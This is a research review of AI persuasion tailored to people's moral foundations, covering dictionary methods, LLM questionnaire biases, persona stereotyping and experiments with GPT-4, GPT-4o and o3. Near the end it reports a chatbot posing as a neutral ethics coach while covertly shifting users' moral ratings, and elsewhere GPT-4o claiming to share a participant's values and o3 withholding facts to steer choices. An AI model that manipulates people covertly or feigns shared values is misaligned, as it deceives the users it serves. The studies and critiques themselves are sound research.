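The oldest method is to count words from a list such as the Moral Foundations Dictionary. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) shows how this can go wrong, using a post from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behavior. The writer asks whether it was wrong to give up on a sister who keeps going back to drugs. A newer version of the dictionary matches one authority word in the post, so the method classifies the post as mentioning authority. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) also warns that simple word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context.

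Classifiers trained on texts that human annotators have labeled by foundation do better. According to *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), they agree well with human labels when they have enough training data and the new texts resemble the training texts. A classifier trained on political tweets might therefore do badly on a nurse's emails. General-purpose language models could cope better with unfamiliar texts, and *Beyond Human Judgment* tests them as annotators on a large scale. Human annotators often disagree about which foundation a sentence expresses, so such a test has no perfect set of correct answers. There is some evidence that models distinguish between the foundations internally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could identify the foundations from a model's internal activity using a simple linear method.

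All these methods detect the moral language in a text, which may not reflect its author's values. A liberal who follows Feinberg and Willer's advice and writes about keeping the land pure will look like someone who cares about purity, and so will a journalist who quotes a sermon. Even perfect agreement with human annotators would not solve this, because the annotators also saw only the text.

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a 2021 study that tested whether writing reveals values by comparing people's MFQ answers with their Facebook status updates. People who scored higher on care, fairness or purity used more words from the matching part of the dictionary, but those who scored higher on authority or loyalty did not. Ideology predicts authority best, so a persuader might learn more by combining a person's ideology with their writing. But a link found across thousands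 of people can be much too weak to infer one person's values.

Researchers can now try stronger methods on the same kind of data. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses 107,798 Facebook posts, about 40 each from 2,691 people who also took the MFQ. It tries to sort each author into a high or low group on every foundation. Even perfect sorting would not show which foundation an author ranks highest.

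### Choosing a frame

If nobody tells a model what the audience values, it relies on defaults it learned in training. Researchers have tried to measure these defaults by giving models the same questionnaires they give people.

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, did this with Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, both now long out of date. They put each MFQ question to a model 50 times and kept the most common answer. Then they calculated how far the model's five scores (*m*) lay from the average scores of a human group (*h*):

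$$D = \sum_{f=1}^{5} |m_f - h_f|$$

Most of the models were closest to conservatives. One version of GPT-3 was 1.2 points from the conservatives in an online sample and 4.0 points from the liberals. The researchers suggested the training data might have a slightly conservative bias.

A simpler explanation is that the models tend to agree with every statement. Conservatives endorse all five foundations fairly evenly, so this tendency makes a model look conservative on this measure. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in four later models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows how far the models' average ratings exceeded those of human liberals and conservatives on a 6-point scale. The last column is for models playing invented people with typically conservative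 traits, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

| Foundation | Neutral prompt, above liberals | Neutral prompt, above conservatives | Conservative persona, above conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | 1.38 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 1.38 |

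With a neutral prompt, the models rated every foundation higher than either liberals or conservatives did. If the gaps are added up as Abdulhai and colleagues did, the models are 4.4 from liberals and 3.5 from conservatives. They would therefore count as conservative by this measure, even though they rated care and fairness higher than liberals did. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues concluded that the neutral answers matched neither side. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions a different bias, toward Western values, which can come from training mostly on English text.

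For persuasion, a model's assumptions about an audience described to it matter more, and the common failure is stereotyping. When Abdulhai and colleagues told GPT-3 "You are politically conservative", its scores became less like a real conservative's than with no instruction, mainly because it gave fairness too little weight. The researchers suspected that it had absorbed a caricature. In a simulated request to give to Save the Children, the "conservative" GPT-3 usually refused to give anything and offered $24 on average, while the "liberal" one offered $96. Studies of real Americans have found that conservatives donate more.

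The newer models in the table made a different mistake. Those told simply to answer as a conservative missed the human scores on all five foundations. Those playing detailed conservative characters overshot on authority and purity by 1.4 points, the largest errors in the whole study. A city that asked such a model to address the hardware store owner might get something like this:

*Decent people follow the rules their fathers followed. Obey the sorting guide, and keep this sacred soil free of filth.*

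A real store owner in Iowa might find that ridiculous. The human answers come from a 2009 study of volunteers, so some of the gap could be due to changes in conservatism since then or an unusual sample. But the researchers knew of no human group that supported authority and purity as strongly as these characters did.

Instructions that name a value instead of a type of person avoid part of this problem. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral value. The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10. The models scored 5.8 points further left on the economic axis when the questionnaire answers endorsed care than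 when they rejected it. For authority, the same change moved scores 6.8 points toward the authoritarian end of the social axis.

In another version, the researchers told each model to act as a political strategist and pick the response most likely to appeal to a voter with those moral views. The shift for authority grew from 6.8 to 9.3 points, and the models chose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" more often. The researchers think this role may exaggerate the connection between morality and politics.

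The study also included a small human comparison, but only for two broader ethical outlooks, not the moral foundations. People who leaned toward utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than people who leaned against it. For the models playing strategist, the differences were 3.5 and 4.6 points. The comparison exaggerates the gap between models and people somewhat, because the models got one-sided profiles while the people were sorted by whichever way they leaned. Still, a strategist who relied on these models would probably overestimate how well a voter's morality predicts their politics.

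The strategist test also differs from moral reframing because the models could change the position to suit the voter. Moral reframing is harder because the position stays fixed. If a model infers from Ruth's respect for authority that she must oppose environmental rules, it has a reason not to try persuading her, but its task was to find an argument for recycling that she would accept.

### Writing the message

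Once someone has chosen a frame, a model can usually stick to it for at least a sentence or two. Yuan and colleagues asked 12 models for brief reasons and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how well each reason reflected the assigned value. In the strategist role, care averaged 4.5, authority 4.4, loyalty and purity 4.1, and fairness 4.0. When the models answered for themselves, loyalty and purity fell to 3.5, while care barely changed, at 4.4. GPT-4o was also one of the 12 models, and it is much easier to keep a short reason on topic than a whole message.

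Different characters can also push a model's moral answers in different directions. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa and colleagues (2025) picked out three characters that caused large changes in MFQ scores. One raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and the third lowered most of the foundations. These are questionnaire scores rather than persuasive texts, however, so we should also look at what models write when nobody specifies a foundation.

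Carrasco-Farré (2024) reanalyzed arguments from an Anthropic experiment in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* Claude 3 Opus and human writers had argued for claims on 56 topics, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Claude's arguments contained an average of 12.1 moral words, compared with 9.9 in the human arguments. Care was the most common foundation in both, averaging 3.4 words in Claude's arguments and 3.0 in the human ones. Claude used "suffering" and "protect" far more often than people did, while people used "love" and "country" more often. Their use of loyalty words did not differ significantly.

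The differences are less certain than they look. The analysis counts 672 responses to Claude's arguments, but 56 claims and four prompts make only 224 arguments, and all the word counts in the paper are multiples of three. Each argument seems to have entered the analysis three times, once for every reader. Correcting for this would make the margins of error about 1.7 times as wide. The overall difference in moral words would still exceed its margin of error, but the difference in care words probably wouldn't.

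*Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a tendency to favor care. The researchers had GPT-4 and two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, write 134,136 attacks on press releases from US defense and research agencies, each using one of 23 rhetorical techniques. They counted the words in these attacks that a moral dictionary lists as virtue words. In GPT-4's texts, 32 percent of these words belonged to care, 26 percent each to loyalty and authority, 12 percent to fairness and 4 percent to purity. Gemma 2 also favored care, but Llama 3.1 favored loyalty.

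GPT-4 and Gemma 2 used more care words than loyalty words in their "flag waving" texts, although an appeal to patriotism should produce mostly loyalty words. GPT-4's texts had 38 percent care words and 23 percent loyalty words, and Gemma 2's had 54 and 22 percent. The dictionary may explain part of this, because it can count a word like "protect" as care even in a sentence about protecting the nation. GPT-4 could follow an instruction that named the foundation more directly. When the technique was an appeal to authority, authority words rose to 42 percent.

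These counts suggest that some models slip back into the language of care, but they don't suggest that models also favor fairness. Because the counts come from single texts, they can't show whether a model that opens with loyalty drifts back to care over a long conversation.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of writing from a partisan point of view. The researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of either a partisan Democrat or a partisan Republican, without naming the party. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split about evenly between the parties, took part. They read messages written by GPT-4 in the role of their own party, GPT-4 in the role of the other party, GPT-4 with no role, or professional political consultants, while a control group read nothing.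 The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged.

Having GPT-4 write as a supporter of the reader's own party made little difference. These messages were 1.2 points more persuasive than its ordinary ones when they argued for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against one, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reported p-values imply margins of error of about 2 points either way, so a gain of more than 3 or 4 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

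Across all the issues, the advantage of own-party messages over other-party messages was small and not significant. Own-party messages did better in two cases, by 4.3 points for the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points against vaccine mandates. A campaign has no reason to send messages in the other party's voice, so the comparison with an ordinary message matters more.

The result may have been weak partly because the role-play wasn't convincing. Readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46 percent of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, and that training on human feedback may have reduced each party to its most common view, which would make the messages sound stereotyped.

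The experiment tests moral reframing only indirectly. The instructions mentioned a party's language and beliefs but no moral foundation, and the researchers didn't measure readers' values. They used only three messages for each combination of position and author, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the results. GPT-4's ordinary messages were already strong, beating the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. But the consultants were all Democrats, and GPT-4 was clearly ahead only on the right-leaning messages.

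### Adapting in conversation

A model can ask someone questions during a conversation, so it doesn't need a perfect profile of them in advance. The canvassers whom Kalla and colleagues studied worked this way. To do the same, a model would have to notice what it doesn't know about the person, ask about it, and plan its next argument around the answer.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of planning in OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behavior in terms of what they know and want. In the game, a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things that the target might like, dislike or not care about, which made nine facts in all, and the target didn't know four of them. If the target learned two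 particular facts, it would choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learned all four, it would choose a different one. The persuader therefore had to work out which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the rest, the persuader had to ask. The target was a bot programmed to respond only to relevant facts, a person who had been assigned preferences, or a person acting on their own preferences. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

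| Target | o3, had to ask | o3, was told | Humans, had to ask | Humans, were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did very well when it already had the information, but no better than chance when it had to ask for it. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, often including the wrong ones. This approach worked with people. When o3 had to find out what people with their own preferences wanted, it asked 0.6 questions and stated 5.1 facts per game, compared with 1.3 and 2.6 for human persuaders.

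People with assigned preferences hardly ever made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information, so this doesn't mean people were easy to fool. They were also more cooperative than the bot, because they could mention what they wanted without being asked and could switch to the persuader's choice when two proposals looked equally good. The bot always kept its original choice in such cases. People acting on their own preferences could also change their minds about what mattered, and Moore and colleagues think the persuaders probably caused this in some cases.

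The 94 percent is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from 18 games, after the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because people's first choices didn't fit the preferences they had given in a survey. With looser exclusions, telling o3 people's preferences no longer improved its results significantly. The game was also about facts and policy preferences, not moral foundations. Newer models may ask more questions.

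If o3's behavior carries over to moral persuasion, a model would make good use of a profile of Ruth supplied by the city, but wouldn't do much to learn about her itself. In response to her complaint about the sorting rules, it would be more likely to give her five facts about recycling than to ask what bothers her.

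## What happened when AI messages were matched to people's moral values

Two research teams have examined whether messages written by OpenAI's models are more persuasive when they better match readers' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). One team asked people to judge climate speeches, and the other had people talk to a chatbot about transgender rights.

### Climate speeches for each foundation

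*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. Most tested ads for phones, sneakers or a holiday, tailored to personality. Three tested moral and political tailoring, using speeches in favor of climate action. ChatGPT wrote one speech for each moral foundation from a one-sentence prompt, such as a request for a short political ad tailored to people who score high on fairness.

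The fairness and loyalty speeches have almost the same structure. The loyalty speech appeals to people who stand up for their community and country, while the fairness speech says that climate change hits low-income communities and people of color hardest. Readers who prefer one speech are therefore probably responding to its moral content and not to a better opening. But the fairness speech is entirely about equality, so it offers little to a conservative who understands fairness as proportionality.

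| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | Divide 100 points among the five speeches according to how persuasive they are | Higher scores on fairness, authority or loyalty went with more points for the matching speech, but higher scores on care or purity did not |
| 196 | Rate all five speeches and say how much they would donate to each politician | The more liberal people were, the more they favored the care and fairness speeches, in ratings and in donations |
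| 320 | Read either the fairness or the loyalty speech, then answer the same questions | Ratings depended on whether the speech matched the reader's ideology, but donations did not clearly do so |

The effects were small. People who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness gave the fairness speech 0.25 standard deviations more points. The corresponding effects were 0.22 for authority and 0.17 for loyalty. The lack of an effect for purity is surprising, since a purity article was the best-known early success in moral reframing on the environment. In a hypothetical donation task, people one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians who used the care and fairness speeches than to those who used the others.

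The experiment with 320 people has the best design, because each person saw one speech and couldn't compare it with the others. Matz and colleagues also preregistered it. They had planned to split participants into liberals and conservatives, but the sample leaned too far left, so they used the full ideology scale instead. The effect on ratings was 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. The effect on donations was 0.08 and could easily be zero.

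These experiments all measured perceived persuasiveness, but none measured people's views on climate change before and after reading. The Norwegian experiment on climate appeals showed that people can like an argument without changing their minds. The 100-point task couldn't have detected persuasion, because the points add up to 100 even if no speech persuades anyone. People in that experiment also filled in the MFQ after judging the speeches, so someone who had just given the fairness speech a lot of points may have been more inclined to say that fairness matters.

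Matz and colleagues didn't test a generic climate speech either, so they acknowledge that they can't tell whether matching made a speech more persuasive or mismatching made it less so. They compared tailored messages with generic ones only in consumer ads, which were tailored to personality. The tailored ads did significantly better for a weekend in Rome but not for sneakers.

### A conversation about transgender rights

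Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, measured people's attitudes before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to the conversation or to a control group that went straight to the final questions. Everyone had already completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and rated how warmly they felt toward transgender people, from 0 to 100.

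The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's moral profile and told it to increase support for transgender rights. They based its instructions on deep canvassing, a method in which canvassers listen without judging and draw out a voter's values and experiences. The instructions told the chatbot to ask for the person's view, affirm the values behind it, make the case in terms of the person's moral foundations and end by suggesting an action. It could also tell simulated personal stories. It might cite medical associations to people who ranked authority highest and religious teachings on human dignity to people who ranked purity highest.

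Conversations lasted about six exchanges and cost around 15 cents each. In one, the chatbot told a participant who had felt uncomfortable around transgender people that "compassion for those who are suffering is a crucial virtue you hold", which is nearly the wording of an MFQ item. It later referred to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as if it shared those values.

Warmth rose by 4 to 5 points compared with the control group, depending on the method of analysis. The table shows estimates adjusted for starting attitudes and dropout, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Warmth is in points and the other outcomes are in standard deviations. The last column shows the immediate effect under the worst-case assumption about dropout.

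| Outcome | Immediately | One week later | Immediate effect, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) | −2.0 |
| Agreement with equal rights and protections | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.14 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) | 0.07 |
| All three combined | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.23) | −0.05 |

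Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded within a week. That seems right for willingness to act, which fell from 0.23 to 0.04. The estimate for agreement with equal rights didn't shrink, but it stopped being statistically significant because more than half of the participants didn't return, leaving 1,155 people and a wider margin of error. The follow-up therefore can neither reliably detect a lasting effect nor rule one out.

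People who scored higher on purity, loyalty or authority changed their views on rights less than others did, even though they are the people moral reframing is supposed to reach. This comparison was exploratory and did not hold for every outcome.

### What the chatbot actually talked about

To check whether GPT-4o had followed its instructions, the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score how much each conversation transcript emphasized each moral foundation. Fairness scored highest in about nine in ten conversations.

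GPT-4o adjusted its messages a little. The researchers' estimates imply that moving from the lowest possible purity score to the highest raised purity's share of the chatbot's moral emphasis by about 7 percentage points, while the same change in fairness score raised fairness's share by 26 points. Crabtree and colleagues suggest that safety training, the examples in their prompt or the topic may have pushed the chatbot toward fairness. Transgender rights are usually argued as a matter of equal treatment, so the topic alone could explain much of the emphasis on fairness.

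To measure how well each conversation fit the person, the researchers multiplied the person's score on each foundation by the chatbot's weight for it and added up the results:

$$M = 100\sum_{f=1}^{5} p_f\,c_f$$

Here *p* is the person's MFQ score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *c* is the chatbot's weight. The published figures imply that the chatbot's five weights add up to 1. The average score was about 69.

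Ruth, the retired nurse, scores highest on care and purity. The table compares an invented conversation that appeals mainly to fairness, as most conversations did, with one that matches her profile.

| Foundation | Ruth's score | Weight in fairness chat | Product | Weight in tailored chat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.45 | 0.360 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
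| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Authority | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Purity | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.35 | 0.245 |
| Matching score | | | 70 | | 73 |

The tailored conversation is quite different, but it scores only 3 points higher. Ruth's score can only range from 57, if the chatbot talks only about her lowest foundation, to 80, if it talks only about her highest. Someone who scores 27 out of 30 on every foundation would get a matching score of 90 whatever the chatbot said. The measure therefore partly reflects how strongly a person endorses moral statements in general, rather than how well the chatbot tailored its argument.

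As a simpler measure, the researchers also counted how many of a person's top two foundations were among the chatbot's top two. Both matched in 36 percent of chats, one in 48 percent and neither in 16 percent. If the chatbot had picked two foundations at random, it would have matched both 10 percent of the time. But many people rank care and fairness highest, so a chatbot that ignored the MFQ and always talked about those two could also have done much better than chance.

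### Did matching cause the gains?

Better-matched conversations were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth. Each additional 10 points on the matching score was associated with about 2 more points of warmth. Gains were 4.8 points larger when a chat used both of a person's top foundations than when it used neither, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. For Ruth, the estimated benefit of switching to the tailored conversation is 0.6 points using the matching score and 2.4 using the count of top foundations.

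These comparisons adjust for people's starting warmth, ideology, engagement, and fairness and care scores, among other things. But they don't show that matching caused the gains, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge.

The main problem is that nobody randomized the matching. The chatbot responded to what people wrote, so people helped determine how well it matched them. For example, two participants might both rank fairness highest. One opens by saying that everyone deserves equal treatment, and the chatbot builds on that. The other says that transgender people are mentally ill, and the chatbot turns to suffering and medical evidence. The first conversation is better matched and probably produces a larger gain, but both are likely because the first person was more open to the argument.

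The randomized comparison can't show whether tailoring increased warmth, because no group had a generic conversation. A chatbot without access to the MFQ answers might have raised warmth by just as much. Spending several minutes on the topic, feeling listened to or guessing what the researchers hoped to find could all have contributed to the increase.

Uneven dropout makes even the overall effect less certain. In the conversation group, 12.2 percent left before the final questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. If people who disliked the topic quit more often, the remaining conversation group would look warmer even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody. This may have happened, since the effect on warmth falls from 5.2 to 4.1 points after adjusting for how people felt at the start.

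The worst-case figures in the table assume that the extra people who stayed in the control group were its least supportive members. Under that assumption, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. But the assumption is extreme, and the effects remain after the ordinary adjustments, so the conversations probably did have some immediate effect.

A different control group would reduce the dropout problem. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk with a model about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations immediately afterward. Since both groups had a conversation, the effort of chatting can't explain the difference. But this design doesn't isolate tailoring either, because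 nobody had an untailored conversation about immigration.

### An experiment that would settle it

To find out what moral matching adds, researchers could tell everyone the topic, so that people who object to it leave before the groups are formed, and then randomly assign the rest to one of four conversations with the same model:

- a chat about something unrelated
- a persuasive chat with no moral profile and no instruction to use moral foundations
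- a persuasive chat based on the person's own MFQ profile
- a persuasive chat based on the profile of another participant, picked at random

If people's own profiles work better than no profile, tailoring adds something, but if a stranger's profile works just as well, the benefit comes from moral language in general rather than from the match. The researchers would also need to check the transcripts during a pilot, because if the chatbot keeps returning to fairness, conversations based on people's own profiles will be nearly the same as those based on strangers' profiles.

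The experiment would need about 1,750 people per group to detect a 2-point advantage for matching, and about 7,000 per group to detect a 1-point advantage. These estimates assume that individual warmth ratings have a standard deviation of about 21 points after adjusting for starting attitudes, as the margins of error in Crabtree and colleagues' study imply.

Crabtree and colleagues call for this kind of head-to-head test. They suspect that tailoring matters more when a model does it throughout a responsive conversation than when it only adjusts a message. This is still a hypothesis, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for customized AI messages over a single generic one.

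### Experiments that randomized the moral strategy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the missing comparison. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain, who rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the experiment. In the persuasive conversations, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, including moral reframing and a simple instruction to be as persuasive as it could.

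Moral reframing did significantly worse than the simple instruction. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that strategies generally persuaded more when they led the model to make more factual claims. Moral reframing may therefore be less persuasive in conversation because a model that talks about values has less room for facts.

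This is strong evidence against simply telling a model to use moral reframing. It is weaker evidence about whether matching works, because the models had no MFQ profiles and had to infer values from what people wrote. A model with an accurate profile might do better. The model given the simple instruction could also adapt to people's replies, so its conversations weren't entirely generic.

In a smaller experiment, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, 2025) tried to get Americans to use less single-use plastic and care more about climate change, but found almost no effect from any approach. People read a fixed text, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to one that first asked about their age, hobbies and obstacles to living more sustainably. Within each format, the messages used one of four strategies. One appealed to moral foundations and social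 norms, and another, called "freestyle", let the model choose its own approach.

The moral appeal did not significantly change attitudes or behavior compared with the freestyle version among the 1,129 people in the analysis. With only about 94 people for each combination of format and strategy, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't measure anyone's moral foundations, so any match between a moral appeal and its reader's values was due to chance.

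The same study gives a good reason not to test moral tailoring on simulated people. Doudkin and colleagues chose their four strategies because these worked best in 15,000 simulated interactions, then ran the main experiment on real people, simulated copies of those people and invented characters. On a 100-point version of the sustainable consumption scale, real people moved by about 2 points, the simulated copies by 14 and the invented characters by 25. A campaign that tested its moral messages on simulated voters would probably greatly overestimate their effect on real voters.

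### Changing values instead of matching them

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's moral values. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and another from whatever produces the best overall outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two and then judged each dilemma on their own.

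People shifted toward the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Two weeks later, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot still scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and those who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.73 higher on outcome-based thinking. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's arguments about particular cases without changing their general outlook.

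The experiment bears only indirectly on moral matching. Each chatbot argued from the same principles regardless of the person's values, and the researchers measured two styles of moral reasoning rather than the moral foundations. But if the finding extends to the foundations, conversations tailored to a person's moral profile could make that profile out of date.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot with a similar aim. Its instructions called it a neutral ethics coach but told it to shift people's ratings of an immoral act within five minutes without revealing that aim. It was to raise ratings that started below the middle of a 9-point scale and lower those that started above it. It used the initial rating only to choose the direction, so it needed no profile of the person's moral values.

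## How much tailoring adds to the persuasive power of AI

Matz and colleagues tested climate speeches and Crabtree and colleagues tested chatbot conversations, but neither team compared its tailored messages with generic ones, so their experiments could not show how much matching a message to people's moral values added. Other researchers have compared tailored and generic messages, but they tailored them to different personal data, such as age, party, personality or people's own reasons for their opinions.

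### Three ways to report the same effect

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. Some people read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own political and demographic attributes. Others read a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, or a generic message written without personal data. The correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points compared with a control group. That figure includes the effect of reading any message on the issue, so the effect of tailoring is the difference between the correctly tailored messages and the mismatched or generic ones.

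| Tailored message compared with | Effect of the comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0 | +4.83 |
| Message tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 | +1.71 |
| Generic message | 6.20 | −1.37 |

The generic message did slightly better than the tailored ones, so a campaign could have sent it to everyone instead. The difference isn't statistically significant, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so tailoring might have added up to about 1 point or reduced the effect by more than 3. Without the generic message as a comparison, the results would have looked more favorable to tailoring. Compared only with a control group, AI microtargeting would have appeared to move opinion by almost 5 points, and comparing correct with incorrect tailoring might have suggested that tailoring helps.

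The generic message was clearly more persuasive on China (11.9 points against 7.3) and NATO (8.4 against 5.6), while the tailored message's lead on digital privacy was not significant. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to work with didn't help either.

A comparison of tailored and untailored messages is fair only if they are equally good in every other way. The same model should write both, at the same length and with the same freedom to use its best arguments. Otherwise, the effect of better writing could be mistaken for an effect of tailoring.

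### How tailoring can do worse than a generic message

Suppose a city has two recycling messages, one that appeals to care and one that appeals to purity. Half the residents respond better to the care message and half to the purity message. The table shows how many points each message adds to support in each group.

| Residents | Care message | Purity message |
|---|---|---|
| Those who respond better to care | 6 | 3 |
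| Those who respond better to purity | 4 | 5 |

If everyone gets the care message, support rises by 5 points on average. If everyone gets the message that suits them, it rises by 5.5. So even perfect tailoring adds only half a point, because the care message already works fairly well on everybody. If the city picks the right message for a share *q* of each group, the average effect is

$$5.5q + 3.5(1 - q) = 3.5 + 2q$$

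This exceeds 5 only when *q* is above 0.75, so the city has to guess right more than 75 percent of the time before tailoring beats the care message. A guess that a conservative cares a lot about purity is right only about 65 to 74 percent of the time.

These numbers are invented, but they show the two conditions that tailoring needs. People have to respond quite differently to different messages, and the persuader has to know who will respond to what. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 didn't meet the second condition because it misjudged or stereotyped particular groups, as it may also have done when it played partisans. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that testing one model with one way of instructing it can't show that AI is unable to personalize well.

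### Two experiments that expected tailoring to help

For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024. One asked 1,862 Americans about immigration, and the other asked 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position, using one of four approaches:

- a single generic message
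- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged people to find their own reasons to reconsider

Persuasion did not increase in that order, although the researchers had expected it to. Significant effects ranged from about 2.5 to 4 points, and the first three approaches were about equally persuasive. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

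Argyle and colleagues designed the experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, so the results make a large benefit from tailoring unlikely but can't rule out a small one. When they had GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries looked much the same across the four approaches. They wanted this similarity so that differences in argument quality couldn't distort the comparison, but it suggests that the tailored messages mostly presented the same case in a different way. Moral reframing gives people a different reason to agree, so the results are weaker evidence against it.

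### A precise estimate from 76,977 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues and tried three ways of using personal data. The experiments were large enough to detect a benefit from tailoring of less than half a point.

The simplest tailoring method was to give the model the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. The second was to train models on earlier conversations, along with participants' opinions, explanations and nine facts about their demographics and politics. In the third, a separate model used all this information to predict which of several replies would persuade the person most. None of these methods added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

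Averaged over all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The same conversations without personal data had an effect of 8.5 points. The total effect of a personalized conversation therefore splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{8.93}_{\text{personalized}} = \underbrace{8.50}_{\text{without personal data}} + \underbrace{0.43}_{\text{added by personal data}}$$

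Personal data accounts for 0.43 of the 8.93 points, or about 5 percent of the total effect. The share is 2.5 percent at the low end of the confidence interval and 7 percent at the high end. If people would have averaged 50 out of 100 without a persuasive conversation, they would average 58.5 after an ordinary one and 58.9 after a personalized one.

This estimate covers only the information the model received about people beyond what they wrote in the chat, so the 8.5 points may already include some benefit from adapting to their replies. That information didn't include people's moral foundations. It did include their own explanations of their opinions, which made little difference even though they should be at least as useful to a persuader as a questionnaire score.

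Other changes mattered more. The table shows how much each one added, and the effect it started from.

| Change | Points added | Starting effect | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
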